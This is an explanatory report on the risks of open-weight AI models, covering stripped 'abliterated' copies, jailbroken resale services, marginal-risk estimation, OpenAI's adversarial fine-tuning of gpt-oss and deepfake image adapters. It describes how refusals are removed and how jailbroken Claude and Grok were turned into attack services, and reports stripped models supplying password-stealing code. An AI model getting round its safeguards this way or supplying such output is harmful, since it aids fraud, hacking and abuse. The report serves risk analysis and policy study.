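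Once a model's weights are released, users can train it further, compress it or remove parts of it. Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can also weaken the safeguards. But the developer chooses which changes to allow, and can stop offering fine-tuning if people abuse it.

When a model runs locally, data never has to leave the user's computer. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company, and a fraudster can do the same with a list of victims. Police who seize the computer may still find the list, but they first need a reason to suspect its owner.

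Once people have copies of a model's weights, the developer cannot recall or correct those copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), notes that an update to an open-weight model takes effect only if users choose to install it. A misuser has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse more often. Three of the framework's eight authors work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases its models openly and so has no obvious interest in exaggerating the drawbacks of open release.

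Some monitoring is still possible after the weights are released. People can run an open-weight model on their own computer, on a rented machine or through a company that specialises in hosting such models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a specialist host knows which models its customers are using, so it could work with the developer to look for abuse. This might catch careless misusers, but others could switch to a rented machine or run the model at home.

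These properties also make open models useful. Outside researchers can check a developer's safety claims, and security teams can adapt a model to protect their own systems without depending on a few large companies.

### Copies without safeguards

Refusals trained into the weights are easy to remove. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and others found that a small part of a model's internal computation could determine whether it refused a request. People have since made altered copies of models that answer almost any request and keep most of the original's abilities. Some developers are trying to make refusals harder to remove.

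Only one person has to remove a released model's refusals. If an expert spends ten hours doing this and 10,000 people download the result, that is less than four seconds of work per user. A fraudster then needs to know only how to find and run a file, not how refusals work.

Models with their safeguards already removed are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags that mean this, such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

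*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face more widely, including for Chinese and Japanese terms, and used a language model to sort the results. It found 12,360 repositories (folders of files) connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 held original uncensored models, while 8,164 held compressed copies. The rest held mixtures of several models or data for training more uncensored models.

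Compressed copies run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. They also make a stripped model harder to remove, since deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. Someone who installs one of these applications may not have to choose a model.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2 per cent. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The study included models that had never learned to refuse, such as the base model GPT-Neo, as well as models whose refusals had been removed. The three totals come from different definitions and search methods, so comparing them would not show whether the number of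 uncensored models is now rising or falling. They also don't measure how many people use the models.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do some of these things, but was not necessarily designed to. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a stripped version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other models advertised for the same purpose were still available a month later, and the company did not explain why it had treated them differently. The 2025 study found that Hugging Face had marked about 17 per cent of the uncensored models as not suitable for all audiences, a label that warns users but does not stop them from downloading the files.

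### What are the stripped models for?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". He calls the safeguards censorship. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, he also says that most demand for models without refusals comes from legitimate research.

Some of the demand for models that refuse less is legitimate. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. A security team may also need a model that will write an attack so that it can test its own systems.

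Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that models stripped of their safeguards help defenders investigate vulnerabilities, but he calls Hugging Face's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making stripped models available to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits do not justify the risk, particularly because nobody can control a model after its release.

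Weidmann could be right about most users, but if 99 per cent of 10,000 downloaders were researchers, the other 100 could still do a lot of damage. There seems to be no good data on the real share, and it can't be inferred from a model's tags. Woodward's distinction is more useful because it concerns people who would misuse a model if they could simply download one but would not manage to alter it themselves. The number of such people is also unknown.

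Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way that lets users adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all its safeguards. Security teams might accept this if the model still did the work they needed, but such a compromise would do little about the copies already circulating with their safeguards stripped out.

### Missing labels and missing records

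A hosted service can mark its output as AI-generated by attaching a label that records which tool made it, or by adding a watermark, a pattern that people don't notice but software can detect. The service usually does this with separate software while it generates the text or picture, and somebody who runs the weights at home can leave that software out. A developer can also train the model itself to add a watermark, but Tse and colleagues explain that users can remove that behaviour by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights.

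Labels on the output of hosted models are easily lost too, for example when someone takes a screenshot of a labelled picture. They still help platforms and fact-checkers identify at least some fakes, but not those made with downloaded models. If most hosted services label their pictures, people may also begin to assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine, which would make fakes from a downloaded model more convincing.

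Losing the records probably hampers investigators more. If the criminals and spies who used Claude had run a downloaded model instead, some victims would still have discovered the break-ins, but investigators might never have learned that a model was involved. The developer also could not have warned other targets during the attacks.

### Hardware, skill and better models elsewhere

The largest open-weight models are hard to run. The memory a model needs is roughly

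memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced groups pose the main risk of misusing the most capable open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, or 500 gigabytes if each weight is compressed to half a byte. A powerful graphics card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes. A misuser with less money can rent hardware by the hour, but usually has to open an account and make a payment that investigators may be able to trace.

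A small model with 8 billion weights needs only about 4 gigabytes when compressed in the same way, so it can run on an ordinary laptop. That is enough for many kinds of misuse. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models to write personalised phishing emails, and people make sexual deepfakes at home with adapted image models. Hardware is therefore a much greater obstacle to someone planning a difficult break-in than to someone who wants to harass a classmate.

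People who choose an open-weight model also give up some capability. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the top eight language models on one leading ranking in October were all closed. This may be why some skilled attackers accept the controls on hosted models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, although Anthropic could in principle detect the activity and cut off access.

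### Paying someone else to run the model

The fraudster may not have to choose between the two routes, because some companies remove a model's safeguards and then sell access to it online. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, began selling such a version of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Customers do not need expensive hardware or huge downloads. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) points out that this also makes the model easier to abuse. The company says the service is for security teams and for businesses testing their own AI agents.

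An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot produce images or video. But TechCrunch found that the company's AI granted a request for code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser, much like the code the imagined fraudster wanted, and another request about cultivating a dangerous pathogen. In October the company launched a cheaper model and advertised that it would not retain customers' prompts or the model's answers, according to Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026). A service like this could have filters, records and bans as strict as those of any other hosted model, but the reseller decides whether it does, and the company that trained the model has no say.

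Other sellers advertise openly to criminals. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that the security company Sophos found could generate malicious software. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that in August 2026 researchers at ThreatDown, another security company, examined a chatbot whose sellers promised cybercriminals "no filters, no guardrails" and publicly listed five price tiers. The researchers found that the sellers were reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

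A customer may not know whether a service like this runs a stripped open-weight model or a jailbroken hosted one, but the difference affects who can shut it down. If the seller depends on Grok, xAI can find and close the accounts involved. If the seller has its own copy of an open-weight model, the developer can't do this, so the police, web hosts and payment companies have to act against the seller instead. Even if they succeed, someone else can start a similar service with the same model.

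## How is the extra risk of a release estimated?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. For example, a fraudster who wants a password-stealing program can use an open-weight model, but could also jailbreak a hosted model or buy a finished program from another criminal, so withholding the open-weight model would prevent only some of the damage. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, contrast marginal risk with absolute risk, the total amount of risk. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because comparing two models is easier than working out the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

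Any estimate of the extra risk needs a baseline, the situation the assessor compares the release with. Williams and colleagues list several, including human performance on the same task, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model.

### Six steps for two kinds of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method that computer security specialists use to analyse attacks. In their version, an assessor first names the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that open models add to the risk and considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions.

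The table applies these steps to sexual deepfakes and spear phishing. Kapoor and colleagues worked through the deepfake case in full but commented only briefly on spear phishing, so the phishing column also draws on the experiments with AI-written emails.

| Step | Sexual deepfakes | Spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | People who alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures, alone or in online groups | Low-skilled fraudsters who leave the writing to a model |
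| Existing risk | Photoshop, face-swapping software, and a Telegram bot that made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | Fraudsters already write convincing emails, by hand or with hosted models |
| Existing defences | Platforms can remove pictures, but little stops people making them | Email filters, login checks and banks' payment checks |
| Added risk | Non-experts can use a shared, fine-tuned model to make pictures of a particular person | No developer can ban the user, but hosted models can write much the same emails |
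| Ease of defending | Hard, because the models run on phones and laptops, though platforms can remove models tailored to real people | Easier, because defenders can improve several checks between the email and the theft |
| Uncertainty | How far people will move to anonymous or encrypted platforms | How well filters catch emails tailored to each recipient |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerably to the risk of sexual deepfakes, but they treat phishing as a problem that existing defences mostly handle. One reason is that a phishing email does no damage until it has passed a filter, persuaded someone and led to a theft. The maker of a sexual deepfake can send it straight to a group chat, and it can hurt the victim as soon as classmates see it.

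The extra risk from releasing a model also depends on what hosted models will do. A fraudster's email about a research job looks harmless, so a hosted model will usually write it, and the fraudster gains little from having the weights. A hosted image generator can refuse to undress a real person, so an open model that will do it adds more risk. But while Grok was undressing women in photos on request in January 2026, open image models added less risk than they would have if every hosted service had refused. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe.

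They argue that filters catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, but the evidence they cite is product information from Microsoft, Apple and Google, including a 2007 introduction to a filter in Internet Explorer 7. None of these sources tests filters on emails that a model has tailored to each recipient. The added risk from open models may still be low, but the better reason for thinking so is that fraudsters can get similar emails from hosted models.

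Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step, and four gave no evidence about how much open models add to the risk. A study with gaps may still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that releasing weights increases it.

Zhang argues that developers often describe the attacker only vaguely, even though a model that adds nothing for a state laboratory might help a lone beginner a great deal. Zhang proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing begins.

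Assessments also go out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models for this. Attackers have since used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. Claude is a hosted model, so this doesn't prove that open weights add to the risk, but it does mean the assessment needs repeating.

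### An invented example

Suppose criminals in one city run a single kind of scam, and that

total loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative models | 1,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Hosted models only | 2,500 | 3% | $5,000 | $375,000 |
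| Hosted and open-weight models | 3,000 | 3% | $5,000 | $450,000 |

Releasing open weights adds $75,000 compared with a city that already has hosted models, and $350,000 compared with a city that has no generative models. If the developer had kept the weights private, the city would have saved only the $75,000, because hosted models had already added the other $275,000.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, $75,000 is a 20 per cent increase over the losses with hosted models alone. That percentage would mean little extra harm if the scam were rare, but enormous harm if it were very common.

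Small errors in the totals can produce a large error in the difference between them. If criminals with hosted models would have made 2,750 attempts instead of 2,500, the total loss from those attempts would have been $412,500, and the added loss from the release would fall by half, to $37,500. In practice, nobody counts the attempts, and the success rate is also a guess.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a careful way to make these guesses. The modellers first use historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice to estimate the risk without language models, then estimate how much the models add. This should work better for fraud, which has a long record of losses, than for an engineered pandemic, which has no such record.

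### When every release looks small

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large total, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. If five more releases each added $75,000 to the losses in the invented city, the total would reach $825,000, more than eight times the loss without generative models.

The order of release also affects who seems responsible. Suppose the open-weight model had come out before any hosted model, and criminals had used it for 2,800 attempts with the same success rate. It would have added $320,000, and the hosted models that followed would have added only $30,000. A developer can therefore make its model look almost harmless by waiting until another developer has released one.

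The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this problem to the story of the frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating, and the 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) repeats the warning about small increases in risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable level of risk seem normal. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more bluntly that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking".

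Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had safety policies that referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Microsoft said it would consider what a model adds to the open-weight models already available, so one company's open release could affect how another judges its own model.

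The total risk stays the same only under conditions that often won't hold. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers would have to know about the rival's more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. A criminal who has never heard of an obscure open-weight model might well misuse a famous one if its developer relaxed the safeguards.

They compare the problem to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill without it. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, because otherwise none of them would be responsible for a death they all helped to cause.

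One option is to keep the baseline fixed, so that the growing total of added risk stays visible however many models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they are using, because their policies are inconsistent about this.

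But a fixed baseline isn't enough to decide whether to release a particular model. In the invented city, the fixed baseline gives $350,000, but withholding the weights would save only $75,000 because the hosted models would still be available. A developer needs the $75,000 figure to judge the effect of its own decision, while a government needs the $350,000 figure to judge whether the total has become intolerable. Publishing both figures would answer much of the objection.

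Somebody also has to decide how much total risk is too much. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators must set a stable limit before they measure marginal risk against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety below the limit, especially for open-weight models, because safeguards are unreliable. A limit on total risk doesn't determine which developer should hold back when several reach it together, so a regulator probably needs to enforce it.

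Another reply is that defenders improve too. If banks in the invented city delayed suspicious payments, and the success rate fell from 3 to 2.5 per cent as a result, the total loss would return to $375,000 even with 3,000 attempts. Tse and colleagues account for this by weighing the dangers of a release against a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They expect open weights to help defenders, but say the overall risk falls only if defences improve faster than attackers gain access to better models.

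Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful method while defenders must guard against all of them, and cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers in the short term. An assessor should therefore count the improvements defenders have already made and estimate the ones they might make separately, with less certainty.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

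OpenAI made one of the most thorough public attempts to estimate marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach a "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

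*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without noticeably weakening its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and solve specialist problems, including finding deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve finding text hidden in a practice system.

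The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level. In biology, they also compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests; similar on average in tests with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | No better on any test |
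| With open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. Training for hacking helped very little, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the model did not reach "High", and the company released it.

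The gpt-oss study is much more informative than checking how often a model refuses harmful requests, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. In some comparisons, the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous. This strengthens their conclusion that it added little extra risk.

The comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. The public could not use that version. If the safeguards on the public version worked reasonably well, attackers would gain more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests. The hacking tests included no other open-weight model, so they cannot show how much more gpt-oss offered hackers than the open models they already had.

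OpenAI may also have failed to find everything the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. An attacker can try again years later with better data and tools, because the weights will still be available. The tests measured the model working alone on tasks related to an attack, so they could not show uplift, and they did not cover ordinary fraud or harassment.

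OpenAI's study also has a conflict of interest that better tests can't remove. The company set the danger level, chose most of the tests and comparisons, and then decided whether to release its own product. The tests with SecureBio help, but they covered only biology. A developer's study would be more convincing if an outside group with no stake in the release could choose the comparisons and repeat the fine-tuning.

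Wallace and colleagues warn that developers have to consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large improvement. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. Their reassuring result therefore applies to gpt-oss in August 2025 and does not prove that later open releases are safe.

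### The benefits of openness

An estimate of marginal risk covers only the harm a release could add. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the risk against the benefits or to count what society loses if the developer keeps the weights private.

The evidence is strongest for research. Kapoor and colleagues list 11 studies that relied on open models, on subjects ranging from watermarks to brain imaging. In one, researchers developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones, which gave the developers of hosted services a chance to fix the weakness. Some studies require a model without safety filters, for example to simulate abusive behavior online. Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment after a company retires the hosted version of a model. But research on how bias gets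 into a model often requires the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. In a 2023 index, major developers of open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones. This doesn't prove that releasing weights makes a company more open about other things, since companies that value transparency may be more likely to release them. Outsiders also can't learn from the weights about working conditions or how people use the model.

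Local models have a clear privacy benefit for organisations such as hospitals and banks, and they can also work where the internet is unreliable. It is much less clear how many organisations would go without AI if they had to use a hosted service.

Open release could plausibly increase competition, because a small company can build a product on an open model without paying to train one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million in computing at early 2024 prices. However, they call the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and doubt that open models will reduce the dominance of a few companies in computer chips. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats it as an open question whether open releases increase or reduce competition overall.

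Defenders can also use open models to look for flaws or respond to a break-in, as Tse and colleagues note. But attackers can use the same models, so defensive uses alone don't show that defenders gain more.

Assessors should measure these benefits against the same baseline as the risks. A new open-weight model that barely improves on existing ones adds little for fraudsters, but it probably adds little for hospitals and researchers too. A developer can't fairly compare the small added risk of its latest model with the benefits of all open models together.

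Although their conclusions differ, Seger and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues both recognise that openness has large benefits. Seger and colleagues accept that releasing the weights of earlier models mostly did more good than harm, but they worry about future models that could help people make biological weapons or attack essential services. They argue that the risks of releasing some of these models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not release the weights of those models, at least at first.

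Their argument depends partly on a difference between models and ordinary software. Programmers can often fix a flaw in open-source software and distribute the repair, but flaws in a model are harder to fix, and attackers can keep using the old version. Seger and colleagues also think that developers can provide many of the benefits of open release in safer ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access, releasing a model in stages and involving the public in decisions about AI. They admit that these alternatives have shortcomings. For example, the developer still decides who gets access, a power that many supporters of open models want to spread more widely.

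Kapoor and colleagues ask for better evidence before governments restrict open models. They criticise Seger and colleagues' analysis of hacking because it does not show that open models have contributed to real attacks, or compare them with hosted models and information on the internet. They also warn that some rules, such as those making developers of open models responsible for uses they cannot see, would be almost impossible to follow.

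The disagreement is largely about who has to prove their case, and the answer should depend on the harm. For phishing, a government can reasonably wait for evidence, because it can measure losses as they occur and strengthen defences in response. Waiting is much harder to justify when the first clear evidence could be an epidemic and nobody can recall the released weights. In that case, the developer should have to show that the added risk is small before releasing the model, preferably with independently checked tests.

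## What followed the release of open image and video models?

Once an image generator's weights are public, its developer can no longer intervene in how people use it. Stable Diffusion, whose weights became public in August 2022, has the longest record of open use. By October of that year, people were sharing versions tailored to sexual content. Model hubs now offer tens of thousands of these versions, most of them adapters for a small number of general models.

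### One model, thousands of variants

OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 four months before Stable Diffusion, but only as a hosted service. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, blocked requests that named celebrities, checked the output and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual pictures out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes in large numbers.

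Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off. The company had trained the model on loosely filtered images from the web, including pornography. At first people mostly made fakes of celebrities. In September 2022, a method called DreamBooth let users teach an image model a new face from three to five photographs, so they could also target classmates and colleagues. Hobbyists built simple interfaces, trained versions of the model on pornography and shared the results, and many nudify services grew out of this work.

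### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, the nonprofit LAION's list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the list for child sexual abuse material. The search relied mainly on digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view the pictures. Software also flagged possible abuse images that were not already known, for child-protection groups to check.

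*Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that a search of LAION's dataset found more than 3,200 suspected illegal images. LAION immediately withdrew the dataset. According to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders already knew the dataset might contain such material.

LAION (2024) later compared the links with more than 16 million fingerprints, mostly from two child-protection hotlines, and released a cleaned version. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that the Stanford search had classed as abuse or likely abuse. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But fingerprints can only find images that somebody has already identified, so the limit does not cover abuse images unknown to the hotlines or to Thiel.

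Nobody has measured how much the suspected abuse images in LAION's data contributed to what Stable Diffusion can do. Thiel's group thinks they probably make abusive output easier to produce. Before the images were discovered, researchers had assumed that models made such pictures by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. A model could do that even if its training data contained no abuse images, so removing only the illegal pictures would have left most of the problem in place. For one cleaned version of the dataset, LAION also removed most of the sexual or otherwise unsafe material, which took out about 176 million entries, nearly 80,000 times the number of suspected abuse links.

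Google built its Imagen generator on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Stable Diffusion was already public, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero that an early version of it could not be taken back.

### The filtered version

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after using software to filter adult content out of its training data. The new version also made it harder to generate celebrities or imitate particular artists, according to Fortune (2022). Many users were angry. The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community for making sexual images, who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing things. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual pictures themselves.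 He added that no critic had explained why it made sense to publish a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children.

Kamachee and colleagues counted how many variants of each model generation on Civitai, the largest hub for such models, were labeled for sexual or other adult content.

| Generation | Training data | Adult variants | Adult variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
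| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Little filtering | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Adult content filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not stated | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates the effect of filtering. The ratios imply that version 2.x had only about 930 other variants, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1.x, so hobbyists largely ignored it for every purpose. The drop from 49 to 20 per 100 is a better measure, but it is still uncertain because anyone who wanted sexual pictures could keep using version 1.x. If the earlier weights had never been public, more people might have taken up Mostaque's suggestion and fine-tuned the filtered model.

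The complaints show that filtering was a real obstacle. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual content. Stability AI then seems to have filtered less strictly for Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, although the model's technical report does not discuss this.

### Adapters of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Almost all were made to generate realistic pictures of a named person, and four fifths were labelled as adapters. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

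The uploads came from 2,804 users, one of whom contributed 975 models. About half uploaded only one. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site, since tips for all these models totaled only about $1,500.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict real people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Models of women accounted for 98 per cent of the downloads on Civitai.

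It is harder to tell how many of these models people used to make sexual pictures. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1 per cent had an explicit tag such as "nude". But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise this use. Download counts are also a poor measure of output, because someone who downloads a file may make thousands of pictures with it or none.

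The timing suggests that Flux, a better general model, increased the supply of "Celebrity" models. Uploads of these jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44 per cent of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

### The 2026 survey of eight hubs

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) give the broadest count so far in *Monet*. They sorted everything that the rules of at least one of seven model hubs prohibited or restricted into ten categories. They then searched those hubs, and an archive that indexes models from other sites, for 99 words linked to these uses. From the models' titles, tags, descriptions and sample pictures, they used GPT-5 to identify which were text-to-image generators and what their makers advertised. This produced 23,947 models shared between October 2022 and May 2026, 95 per cent of which were adapters.

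Sex and nudity was by far the largest category, with 75.74 per cent of the models. The table shows the most common uses and the ones most relevant to abuse. A model can appear in several rows.

| Advertised use | Models | Share of all 23,947 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 73.1% |
| Explicit sexual content or fetishes | 9,623 | 40.2% |
| Infringing intellectual property | 9,065 | 37.9% |
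| Realistic-style sexual content | 5,934 | 24.8% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 4.6% |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4.0% |
| Real people's likenesses | 935 | 3.9% |

Most of these models are not tools for sexual deepfakes. Only three of the seven hubs restrict the sexualised poses in the top row, and many of the models produce drawn characters instead of realistic people. The 1,105 models for minors in sexual contexts and the 935 for real people are much more worrying, although they are a small part of the total. At least 16 of the models of real people targeted specific content creators and, according to their descriptions, were trained on those creators' social media posts.

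Wang and colleagues tested whether 170 of the adapters worked as advertised. An AI model rated the harmfulness of the pictures they produced on a scale from 1 to 5. For requests that matched the advertised use, the average was 3.42 for the adapters, compared with 3.07 for the general models they were built on. The general models could already produce a good deal of harmful material, and the adapters mainly made it more specialised.

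The total has several weaknesses as a measure of misuse:

- A keyword search misses models whose makers avoid obvious words. Wang and colleagues found 66 with disguised names, such as words with numbers in place of letters.
- They counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, separately, so there are fewer than 23,947 distinct models.
- When people checked a sample, about 12 per cent of GPT-5's positive classifications were wrong.
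- The survey records what makers advertised, not what users made.

The survey also can't show what share of all image models serve prohibited uses. GPT-5 flagged 83 per cent of the image generators it examined, but the survey had used keywords to select those models.

Some makers of these models run businesses. One group of 668 connected models led customers to a price list of 649 characters and styles, and to a record of 914 completed commissions. Customers could also use 3,928 of the models online, without their own hardware, through Runware, which runs image models for software developers.

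### When Civitai tightened its rules

Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on the archive, which publishes no content rules. Models from that day make up almost half of those in the survey dated April 2025.

A few archivists may have copied the files in bulk. The stored copies that Wang and colleagues traced came from only 424 accounts, and the number of new models created on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Bulk copying therefore seems more likely than their suggestion that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of hub.

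Wang and colleagues found that 40.76 per cent of the models in their survey were mirrored, meaning that a hub had copied or indexed them from another site. Most of these were on the archive, where every model comes from another site. On the other seven hubs, about 9 per cent of models were labelled as mirrored. Of the archive's 8,318 models, 997 (11.99 per cent) had been removed from Civitai but were still available. These 997 were about 4 per cent of all the models in the survey.

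In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai went further and banned models of real people. About 5,000 of these models ended up on Hugging Face, which already prohibited sexual content made without consent. But Kamachee and colleagues cite reports that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

There were only about 15 per cent as many re-uploaded models as "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai five months earlier. Other copies may exist in private collections, but those would have been harder for a casual user to find. Comparing the 935 models of real people in the 2026 survey with the earlier 34,439 doesn't show how far the supply fell, because Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for words such as "nudify".

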